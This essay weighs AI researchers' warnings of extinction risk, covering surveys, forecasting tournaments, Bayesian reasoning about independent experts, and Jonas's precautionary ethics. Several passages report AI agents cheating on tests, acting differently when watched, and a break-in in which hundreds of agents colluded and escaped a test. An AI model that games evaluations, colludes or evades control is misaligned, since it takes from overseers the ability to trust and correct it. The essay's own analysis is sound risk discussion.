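The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its newest results in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied (2,052), and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, and the mean was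 18.3%.

In the 2023 survey the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median later doubled to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points. The doubling may overstate the change, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 4%, if none of the people who ignored the invitation would have gone that high, to well over 90%, if all of them would have. It is probably far from both extremes, but there is no way to tell from the survey where it lies. Portfolio also notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they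 used to.

The wording of the question also affects the forecasts. Respondents saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, they said 2098. The two events are nearly the same, so people whose answers differ by 56 years can't have a very settled view of the future.

Some researchers object to asking about extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would kill everyone. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers think the risk is a concern (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). When a team at University College London used open-ended questions, only 3% of respondents mentioned an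 apocalypse, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Both results can be right, because a researcher who doesn't mention extinction unprompted may still give a probability for it when asked.

The survey's 10% and Hubinger's 10% are also very different claims. The survey question set no deadline and counted outcomes in which people survive without power, whereas Hubinger was giving the chance that everyone would die within ten years. If that risk stayed the same in every later decade, the chance of extinction within a century would be about 65%. It probably wouldn't stay the same, since most of the danger would come when superintelligence first arrived. The survey therefore doesn't show that half of all AI researchers agree with him.

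Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a more recent survey on policy favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show how likely they think disaster is, because someone who puts the probability at 1% could favour this policy and someone who puts it at 20% could oppose it.

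### Superforecasters and AI experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent several months estimating the chances of various catastrophes and trying to persuade one another. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars a year or so ahead. The rest were mostly experts on particular dangers. The median AI expert estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster, and the discussions hardly narrowed the gap.

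The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and had them argue for eight weeks in 2023. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The groups still differed by a factor of more than 150 after sharing their evidence for that long, so their disagreement probably isn't about facts that one side has missed.

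In 2025 the institute checked the tournament forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached it that July. By the usual measure, the ratio of the two probabilities, this one result favours the experts' view of AI progress by nearly four to one. Across all the questions, though, neither group was clearly more accurate, and the forecasters most worried about extinction did no better than those least worried.

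This should make the superforecasters' 0.38% less reassuring, since some of them were presumably calm because they expected slow progress. But the experts correctly predicted that machines would get better at mathematics, which doesn't mean they are better at predicting whether such machines will escape control, or whether people could stop them if they did. The institute still collects forecasts that it can check later. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, which summarises Bloomberg's discussion of those polls, concludes that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all, and that the next best answer is "probably not", at odds that are still worrying.

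### Five experts or one source

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system will escape its developers' control. She then learns that five experts are alarmed by it. Such experts are alarmed by about 60% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones, so each expert's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 3.

The sum is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

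odds afterwards = (1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Odds of 27 to 1 are a probability of about 96%. The minister should be very worried.

She then learns that none of the five has seen the system. They all read the same leaked test report and accepted its author's interpretation. Their alarm now counts as one piece of evidence, so the odds are 3 to 9 and the probability is 25%.

| Separate sources behind the five alarms | Probability of danger |
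|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 96% |

The minister would therefore learn more from briefly asking each expert how they came to be alarmed than from finding a sixth expert who had read the report.

Agreement among people who have seen the same evidence can still be informative if each of them examined it separately. If five doctors separately examine one X-ray and all see a fracture, it is unlikely that any of them misread it, but a nurse could still have put the wrong name on the X-ray. Similarly, if five researchers each worked through the logs of the Hugging Face break-in and agreed, that would protect the minister against one person's misreading, but the incident could still have been a freak event.

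She also needs to know how many experts weren't alarmed. On the figures above, an expert stays calm about 40% of dangerous systems and 80% of safe ones, so each calm expert halves the odds of danger. If five of ten experts are alarmed, the probability of danger is about 46%. If 15 of 20 independent experts were calm, it would fall below 0.1%, because a dangerous system should have alarmed about 12 of them. Real experts influence one another's calm as well as their alarm, so the true figure would be less extreme. But a newspaper that interviews only the five alarmed experts could lead its readers to put the probability at 96% when the full panel's reactions suggest the system is safe.

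### How separate the September warnings were

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts two days after Coxon's resignation. These warnings can't count as nine separate sources. Coxon and Hubinger worked for the same company and had both signed the July letter, as had hundreds of their colleagues. The copy of the signatory list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 names, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic and 330 who worked at OpenAI. Coxon told reporters that he had heard the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" inside Anthropic, and people who use the same phrases have usually shared arguments too.

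The warnings aren't all copies of Coxon's. Christiano had published his estimates three years earlier, and Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Coxon's post probably influenced when people spoke more than what they believed, so the burst of warnings is weak evidence that AI became more dangerous in September. The warnings might reasonably count as two or three independent sources, or arguably fewer if all these people learned to worry from the same few books and online forums.

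### What alarm adds to a number

Hubinger gave his probability with an exclamation mark. If his figure already reflects everything he knows, a listener who raises it to 20% because he sounds frightened counts the same evidence twice. The redundancy objection therefore applies here too, except that the alarm is redundant given the probability rather than the facts.

Coxon's alarm makes it more likely that he means what he says. People can state a probability without believing it, but a resignation is harder to fake. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, although he still holds shares in OpenAI. Signing the July letter was less risky. OpenAI had said that the world might one day need to pace AI development, in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Anthropic's chief executive had signed,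 so most employees who signed weren't defying their bosses. Sincerity removes only one reason for doubt, however, since Yampolskiy and LeCun are presumably both sincere and at least one of them is badly wrong.

Coxon also claimed that senior people soften their language in public and express fear in private. If so, their published risk estimates are too low, and their private alarm is a reason to adjust them upwards. But fear may also have inflated the estimates, since experiments have found that frightened people are more pessimistic about risks in general. An outsider who sees only the alarm and the estimate can't tell whether to adjust it up or down.

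Alarm could also reflect tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and can't fully put into words. Several comments on the July letter seem to draw on such knowledge. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that after a decade in AI she is still surprised every few months by how fast it advances, no matter how often she revises her predictions. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, described models doing more of his team's work every month. Someone in his position may well notice a change in pace before it appears in published figures.

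On Harrison's view, an emotion justifies a judgement only if it comes from learned competence, which needs feedback. These researchers get constant feedback about how fast models improve. They get some about whether models cheat in tests or behave differently when they notice they are being tested, which Coxon called "just a daily fact" of working with them. Nobody has had any feedback about extinction. The researchers' alarm therefore deserves a good deal of weight as evidence that AI is advancing quickly and that developers don't fully control it, but much less as evidence for any particular probability that everyone will die. Joseph wrote that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous and that it would be prudent to be able to slow down, which is about as strong a claim as his experience supports.

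Some of the alarm is about what risk is acceptable, rather than how likely disaster is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He meant that nobody should accept such a risk. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He objected instead that private companies were gambling with everyone's lives, and that objection would still apply if the chance of disaster were 1%.

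Researchers have no special authority on that moral question. Philosophers such as Alison Hills have argued that relying on someone's word is less satisfactory in morality than in matters of fact, because one doesn't come to understand the reasons. A citizen who can't inspect an AI model has to take Nanda's word for what it does, but she can decide for herself whether a company may expose her to a 10% chance of death without asking her. His moral alarm can still make her consider what a 10% chance of extinction would mean.

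### Why worried people study AI safety

Most people who take jobs in AI safety were worried before they started, so one would expect them to still be worried ten years later whether or not AI is dangerous. A Harvard event on AI and extinction shows how strong this kind of selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk was about 50% before anyone spoke, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

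The interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit group, published in autumn 2026 have the same weakness. Palisade filmed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and released 12 of the interviews. One interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Viewers therefore can't tell from the films how common such worry is among insiders.

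In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. Those who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. The survey can't show whether learning the theory makes people worry because the theory is good, or whether people learn it because they already worry. Intelligibberish remarks that each side considers the other uninformed.

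Years of thinking about catastrophe may make it seem more likely. In a 1978 study by the psychologist John Carroll, people who had imagined one candidate winning the American presidential election then thought that result more likely. A researcher who spends every working day on how an AI system might seize a power grid has imagined it in far more detail than Carroll's volunteers imagined the election. But exposure can also dull fear, as it does with X-rays, and people who watch AI agents misbehave every week may come to find it normal. Long exposure therefore does not necessarily make experts too afraid.

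Selection also makes the people who build AI models likely to be calmer about the danger than a random group of equally knowledgeable people. Anyone convinced that AI will kill everyone is unlikely to apply for a job making it more powerful, and those who become convinced later, as Coxon did, tend to leave. Nanda says that he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger. That is a reasonable motive for staying, but it also gives him a reason to keep believing that his work helps.

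### Money, hype and enthusiasm

Many people suspect that warnings of extinction are advertising, because they imply that the product is very powerful. Bareis and colleagues make a more careful version of this charge. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations and descriptions of AI as a humanlike rival. They argue that doomsday scenarios work like hype, because they attract attention and draw effort away from addressing present harms and the power of large technology companies.

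This is a good reason not to expect a reliable probability from the academic literature. It also bears on whether researchers' judgements are independent, because any alarm that came from those papers would share their weaknesses. But the review covers papers that were in the databases by September 2024, long before the break-in at Hugging Face, and weak arguments for a danger don't show that the danger isn't real.

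The theory that the warnings are advertising fits some of them badly. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain by inflating Anthropic's value. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey don't work for the leading companies, and their median was also 10%. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 and cited fears about safety, although it acknowledges that the company may have been planning to wait anyway. Anthropic went ahead with a sale that could value it at about $2 trillion, while its chief executive called for slower development. A cynic can explain both decisions, but a theory that fits opposite decisions is weaker for it. The most sensible attitude may be that of Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, who told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

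People can also have an interest in saying that AI is safe. A company that wants customers and few regulations benefits if people think its products are safe. LeCun worked for Meta until 2025 and then founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he has a stake in the view that language models are a dead end. Neither his stake nor Phuong's salary makes their views wrong.

People in this debate seldom count enthusiasm as an emotion, although Roeser made the point about experts in general. If the affect heuristic applies to developers as it did to students rating nuclear power, a developer who is delighted that a model can do a month's work in a day will tend to think it safer as well as more useful. His optimism needs the same test as Hubinger's alarm. If every model since 2020 has thrilled him, his delight at the latest one is not evidence about its safety.

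Fear can also speed up AI development. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on. By his account, Anthropic's staff fear both what AI might do and what would happen if someone less careful built it first, so we can't infer from their fear alone that they want to stop.

### What would change the weight of an alarm

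If someone would be alarmed whatever happened, their alarm isn't evidence about what did happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for about two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. His arguments may be right, but his alarm about a new model is almost no evidence about that model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who is better known for wanting to go faster, called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Since he isn't easily alarmed about AI, his reaction is better evidence that this incident was serious. It would be weaker evidence if he had reacted the same way to several harmless incidents.

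Knowing what would calm worried researchers would help show whether their alarm is evidence of danger. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote beside his signature that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but that faster automated research could make it so. His concern could rise or fall with that pace, which can be measured. If researchers became less worried after a year in which models stopped evading their tests, that would suggest they were responding to danger. Outsiders should discount their alarm if it grew whether results were good or bad.

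Dated predictions would also help. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already". Because he said "could", a quiet 2027 would count only slightly against him. Suppose a researcher instead predicted that by a certain date an AI system would copy itself to outside computers and evade its developers for a month. That prediction could clearly fail, so if it came true, outsiders would have good reason to listen to her next warning.

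Companies could test for selection by surveying all their technical staff anonymously. If the people who train the models were as worried as the safety team, the worry could hardly be due to who applies for safety jobs. Joseph's and Coxon's backgrounds in pretraining hint at this, but two people are too few to show it. AI Impacts could press a few hundred randomly chosen people who ignored its invitation to answer one question. If their median was also near 10%, the low response rate would matter much less.

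Researchers could go further with an experiment. They could randomly assign engineers with no stated view on AI risk to read transcripts from either a troubling test or an uneventful one, then ask how worried they were without telling them which kind they had read. If only the first group became alarmed, the experiment would provide a measured likelihood ratio for alarm at transcripts. That ratio would show how strongly alarm indicates trouble in a test, but not how strongly it indicates that AI will end the world.

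An insider's alarm matters less as evidence of danger as outsiders learn what the insider knows. At OpenAI's invitation, two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to cheat it. When no outsider has examined a model, an employee's alarm may be the only sign of danger the public gets.

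## Whether fear should decide when AI development must stop

A government that hears AI researchers warn of catastrophe may have to act before anyone can tell whether they are right. One proposal is that people should give their fears priority over their hopes when a technology might do irreversible harm. Its best-known defender is the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993), who wrote mainly about environmental damage and biotechnology. Dinneen (2014) notes in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that Jonas's work laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, the idea that officials should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof.

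### Jonas's heuristics of fear

People often find out how much they value something when they are about to lose it. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), Jonas turned this observation into a method he called the "heuristics of fear". He thought that people recognise what is bad much more easily than what is good, so moral philosophers should consult fears before wishes. "Heuristic" can mean a mental shortcut, but its Greek root means "to discover", and Ferguson (2025) argues in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* that Jonas mainly had discovery in mind.

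The method starts with imagining a technology's distant effects, using as much science as possible. People then have to make an effort to let those effects frighten them, because the fate of future generations doesn't frighten anyone in the way a knife does. Jonas considered both steps duties. People can't feel fear at will, so a duty to be afraid sounds odd. Ferguson suggests that the duty is to direct one's imagination, as a driver does by deliberately recalling a near miss at a junction when approaching it again.

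Suppose someone imagines AI systems that keep everybody healthy, rich and entertained, and also make every important decision. Nobody dies in this future, so anyone who counted only expected deaths would find nothing wrong with it. If she recoils from it, she may discover that she values people running their own affairs. That discovery doesn't depend on how likely the future is. Jonas made the same point about moral principles, which he thought people could learn from scenarios that were merely possible.

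She could still be mistaken about the value. Many people recoiled from "test-tube babies" in the 1970s, but most of their grandchildren see nothing wrong with in vitro fertilisation. Jonas accepted that the things people fear most aren't always the things that most deserve fear. He didn't think fear should have the last word in the search for what is good, but he called it a useful "first word".

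Jonas also argued that, when making decisions, people should listen more to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. Ferguson reports that Jonas expected industrial civilisation to end in ecological catastrophe unless it changed course, but Jonas also gave a reason for the rule that doesn't depend on that forecast. In a passage reprinted in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, he bases the rule on the fact that nobody can predict the long-term effects of technology. The rule also rests on an axiom that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole.

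Jonas allowed a leader to stake everything that other people have only in exceptional cases, sometimes to avert the greatest evil but never to achieve the greatest good. He thought this ruled out the great gambles of technology, because people undertake them to improve on what they have, not to save it or to end something unbearable. On this view, a company can't justify a risk of extinction by promising abundance. A company that promises to cure childhood cancer could argue that the disease is unbearable, but Jonas would presumably answer that the end of humanity is a greater evil. The company would have a better case under his exception if it could show that only advanced AI would stop an engineered pandemic.

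### The case for shutting it all down

Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, uses Jonas to defend Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that a six-month pause was far too short. He also wanted a limit on the computing power anyone may use, tracking of every advanced chip sold and, if necessary, air strikes on data centres that broke the rules. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years.

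Henriques says he isn't competent to defend Yudkowsky's technical claims, so he compares the two possible mistakes. If Yudkowsky is right and development continues, everyone dies. If the enthusiasts are right and development stops, the world loses only some technological progress and some competition between companies. Henriques concludes that the mere possibility of extinction justifies stopping until there is enough evidence to dismiss the dire forecasts.

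Henriques's argument could justify Yudkowsky's policy without supporting his prediction. Yudkowsky wrote that extinction was the obvious result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions. Henriques's argument requires only that extinction might happen, which even someone who thinks it very unlikely can accept.

Kritski and Almeida (2026) draw a more limited conclusion from Jonas in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*. They worry about weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and set aside the idea of machines exterminating humanity. They argue that fear of such weapons could build support for limits on them, as fear of nuclear catastrophe built support for arms control. They don't call for an end to AI development in general, so giving priority to the bad forecast evidently doesn't settle how much people should give up because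 of it.

### When a small probability is enough

Decision theory offers a way to compare the two mistakes Henriques describes. Let *p* be the probability that continuing leads to disaster, *B* the benefits lost by stopping when AI would have been safe, and *L* the loss from failing to stop in time.

| | Continuing would be disastrous (probability *p*) | Continuing would be safe (probability 1 − *p*) |
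|---|---|---|
| Stop | No loss | Lose *B* |
| Continue | Lose *L* | No loss |

The expected loss from stopping is (1 − *p*)*B*, and the expected loss from continuing is *pL*. Stopping is better when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The threshold is 1% if the disaster would be 99 times as bad as a needless halt, and 10% if it would be nine times as bad.

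When the threshold for stopping development is low, even weak evidence can change the decision. Suppose the threshold is a 1% probability of disaster, and an official who puts the probability at 0.6% learns that people who have worked with the system are afraid of it. If such fear is twice as likely when a system will cause a disaster as when it won't (a likelihood ratio of 2), the probability rises to about 1.2%, which is above the threshold. If the fear is equally likely in both cases (a ratio of 1), the probability stays the same, so the fear can't change the decision at any threshold.

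The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse has used the same reasoning to explain why people and other animals are so often frightened when there is no danger. Suppose that an animal uses 200 calories to flee, and that being clawed by a tiger would do as much harm as losing 20,000. The animal should flee from a noise whenever the chance of a tiger is above 1%. Near that threshold, about 99 of every 100 escapes are unnecessary, even though its fear is working properly. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with a detector that goes off whenever they burn toast so that it will never miss a fire.

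A list of earlier technologies that frightened people and turned out fairly safe doesn't alone show that fear of AI is poorly calibrated. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes a passage in which Jonas says it would be "the height of injustice" to mock alarmists when things turn out well, because they gave the warning to prevent the disaster. Programmers spent years correcting the dates in old software before 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded there had never been a problem.

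This defence can't excuse every alarm. If people raise 1,000 alarms, each over a danger they consider at least 1% likely, and none of the dangers is real, they are probably responding to the wrong things. Natural selection set the fear in Nesse's example over countless encounters with predators, which killed the animals that were too calm. It has had no such opportunity to set people's fear of AI. The smoke detector principle shows that a fear of AI could be set at the right level even if most of the alarms it causes are false, but it gives no reason to think that people's actual fear is set at that level.

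False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, argues that the failure of superintelligence to appear caused a backlash in public debate. It notes that the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain gave way to an AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025.

### Caution without exaggeration

Two ministers want to stop the development of an AI system. One puts the probability of disaster at 2% and thinks a disaster would be 99 times as bad as a needless halt. The other puts the probability at 50% because the thought of extinction terrifies her. If the evidence supports 2%, only the second minister is wrong about the probability, even though they recommend the same policy.

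The two ministers' beliefs would lead them to make different decisions outside AI policy. Someone who really expects a 50% chance of extinction within ten years has little reason to pay into a pension, but someone who expects a 2% chance should keep paying. And if stopping AI development turned out to be so expensive that the threshold for stopping rose to 20%, only the first minister would change her mind.

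An exaggerated probability can also make people act against their own values. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of only 0.5%, and a third minister accepts a threshold of 1%. By her own standard, she should let development continue. But if she raises her estimate to 2% because extinction would be so terrible, she will stop it. She will have counted the badness of extinction twice, once in *L*, where it belongs, and again in *p*.

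Some people overestimate AI risk because they misunderstand the technology. Human-IST's *New paper* (2026), which summarises the review by Bareis and colleagues, notes that some of the literature on existential risk attributes consciousness or sentience to computer systems. Someone who imagines that a machine feels resentment may overestimate the danger, though an unconscious system could still be dangerous.

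Someone who demands a halt just as firmly at a risk of one in a billion as at one in 100 is showing probability neglect, not applying a low threshold. Jonas's rule makes this mistake easy, because he tells people which forecast to listen to without saying how unlikely a forecast must be before they may ignore it.

### The dangers of stopping

Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle because precautions are risky too. If officials must prevent every possible serious harm, they cannot approve a new medicine, because it might hurt patients, or delay it, because other patients might die waiting. Taken literally, the principle forbids every option. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

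Henriques's comparison is open to this objection, because he treats a needless halt as only a pause. The pause could last 30 years. Suppose that safe AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that a disaster would kill all eight billion people alive today. The halt would then lead to 30 million deaths, and the threshold for stopping would be about 0.4%. If safe AI would save ten million lives a year, the threshold would be nearly 4%. Experts' estimates of the risk of extinction range from below 0.01% to far above 10%, so people who agreed on how many lives were at stake could still disagree about stopping.

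Henriques also reports Yudkowsky's plan for air strikes but leaves the harm they could cause out of the comparison. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war that killed millions, even if the fears about AI were mistaken.

Less careful rivals are a more immediate problem. Henriques quotes the journalist Ezra Klein's warning that if one company or country slows down, others will speed up. Henriques takes this as a reason to expect that no halt will happen, but it also bears on whether a partial halt would be wise. The simple formula assumes that stopping removes the danger. If it doesn't, what matters is how much stopping reduces it:

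(risk if we continue − risk if we stop) × *L* > (1 − risk if we continue) × *B*

Suppose the risk is 5% if a country continues and *L* is again 99 times *B*. Stopping then has to reduce the risk by just under one percentage point to be worthwhile. A worldwide halt with inspections that reduced the risk to 1% would easily meet that threshold. If the country stopped alone and a reckless rival took the lead, the risk might rise to 6%, and the country would have given up the benefits of AI while facing more danger.

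Alexander Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, and his co-author Nicholas Zamiska argue, in a passage quoted in Naked Punch, that the fear of having "sharp tools" turned against us is no reason to stop building them. They may be right that a rival with better weapons is dangerous, but this doesn't show that the tools are safe for the people who build them. Officials have to estimate both risks, and fear of a rival can distort the comparison as badly as fear of AI.

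Jonas could accept much of this, since he wanted people to imagine the remote consequences of what they do, and a halt has consequences too. Sunstein supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that officials also weigh the precautions' drawbacks. They still disagree about Jonas's axiom, because Sunstein would let a large enough benefit justify a small enough risk to humanity and Jonas would not.

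### If the loss has no limit

Jonas's axiom holds that no benefit could justify gambling with humanity's existence, which in effect makes *L* infinite. The threshold then falls to zero, so any fear of extinction with even a tiny chance of being right is a reason to stop.

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and two of them sued to stop it. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with more energy for billions of years without destroying it. Their argument was very good, but the chance that they had made a mistake wasn't exactly zero. Someone who gave extinction infinite weight would therefore have had to stop the collider, but also to run it, because there was a tiny chance that its discoveries would one day save humanity.

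Treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss helps, but the threshold then depends heavily on who is counted. If *L* includes a trillion future people who would never live if humanity went extinct, and *B* is still 30 million lives, the threshold falls to 0.003%. Even Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% might not be low enough to allow development to continue. But future people would also benefit from safe AI, so anyone who counts them in *L* must also count them in *B*.

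It also helps to require that the reason for the fear survive informed criticism. The fear of black holes didn't. Fear of losing control of AI has so far done better, since there is no natural precedent showing that AI is safe, and AI agents broke out of a test in July 2026. Jonas himself said that mere possibilities were enough for discovering moral principles, but Henriques treats a mere possibility as enough to stop an industry, which needs a stronger justification.

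### Paralysis and politics

Fear can also make people freeze or despair. Defenders of Jonas answer that he meant a different kind of fear. Henriques distinguishes *medo*, which paralyses people, from *temor*, an active concern that makes them take responsibility. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) points out in *The Heuristics of Fear* that Jonas wanted fear to inspire courage in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. But people can't choose which kind of fear they will feel, and Ferguson objects that Jonas gives them little help in turning fear into useful action. Henriques himself sounds closer to despair than to *temor* when he ends his paper by remarking that the end of the world is easier to imagine than any restraint on capital and technology.

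Ferguson also asks who should be afraid, and how much. Jonas made no exception for children or for people with no influence over technology. It seems reasonable to expect more fear from the head of an AI company than from a nine-year-old, who might lose sleep over AI but can't do anything about it.

Jonas recommended fear because he thought people were too complacent. Franzini Tibaldeo quotes him as saying that hope and daring should guide people in some periods, but not in his own. His advice to cultivate fear therefore doesn't apply to someone who already lies awake worrying about AI, and she may need encouragement to look at the evidence against her fears.

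The political danger is harder to dismiss. Jonas wrote that a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny might be better than liberal democracy at imposing the sacrifices he thought necessary, and he mentioned Plato's noble lie, a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Dinneen and Franzini Tibaldeo read these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing while they can still do so freely. This reading is probably too generous, because Jonas insisted in his memoirs, which Ferguson quotes, that some limits on freedom would be essential for survival, and he knew that critics had called him authoritarian for it.

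A worldwide halt on AI would also require considerable state power, because governments would have to track chips and inspect data centres. A government that wanted this power for other reasons would have a motive to exaggerate the danger. If it did, public fear would lose its value as evidence, because people would be equally frightened whether or not AI was dangerous. Officials who ask for a halt should therefore publish their evidence and let independent experts challenge it.

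### One year or thirty

After these objections, Jonas's rule no longer supports stopping AI whenever somebody can imagine it killing everyone, but it gives better support to short pauses. In the earlier example, where safe AI would save a million lives a year, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by about one in 8,000. If safe AI would save ten million lives a year, the pause has to reduce the risk by about one in 800. People can also end a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but they can't reverse extinction.

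The pause has to reduce the risk, though. It could easily do so if engineers spend the year learning to detect systems that cheat on their tests, but it could make matters worse if they only wait while rivals catch up. Yudkowsky would say that one year is too short to learn enough. That is a reason to extend the pause if the first year's results are bad. Those results would be easier to judge if the government had said beforehand which results would let development resume. Henriques's condition, that there be enough evidence to dismiss the bad forecasts, needs to be made precise in the same way, since no evidence can show that a disaster is impossible.

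Jonas's axiom also affects who must provide evidence. A company that exposes everyone to a risk of extinction for the sake of progress should have to show that the risk is low enough, because the company chose the risk and the other people exposed to it didn't. His critics can accept this even if they reject his absolute ban, provided that they also require those who call for a halt to meet a similar standard regarding the harm to patients who would wait longer for a cure.

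An official could apply all of this without being afraid. The threshold depends on *p*, *B* and *L*, which a calm person can estimate as well as a frightened one, and perhaps better in the case of *p*. But she has to decide what to include in *L*. If she counts only deaths, she will see nothing wrong with a future in which AI systems make every important decision for a healthy and contented population. She might need to feel some fear of that future to realise that she had left something out.

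## What public fear of AI in the polls is evidence of

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A few months earlier, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that only 6% of 3,008 registered voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. An official who wants to learn from the public's fear has to look first at what each poll asked.

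### Fear, belief and policy

Few polls ask about fear itself. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 41% of 2,000 people in the UK agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI" and 28% disagreed. Chapman University in California asks Americans every year how afraid they are of many things. In the spring 2026 data, AI entered the top ten fears for the first time. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI "harming the political process" came third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year.

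Most other polls ask whether people are concerned, which someone can be while calm. Polls about the same danger can also get very different results. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 33% told an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October that there was a "high risk" of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In Jain's poll, 27% called extinction likely. These answers are compatible, because someone who puts the chance at 5% has good reason to be concerned but wouldn't call extinction likely.

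A quarter of the voters in Jain's poll thought AI was likely to end humanity but didn't rank it among their top two issues. They may not have meant it, or they may have believed it without feeling much. Some may think that nothing they do would help. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who worries about losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press that he couldn't do anything to control AI. A poll answer is weak evidence of fear if the person giving it feels no urge to act.

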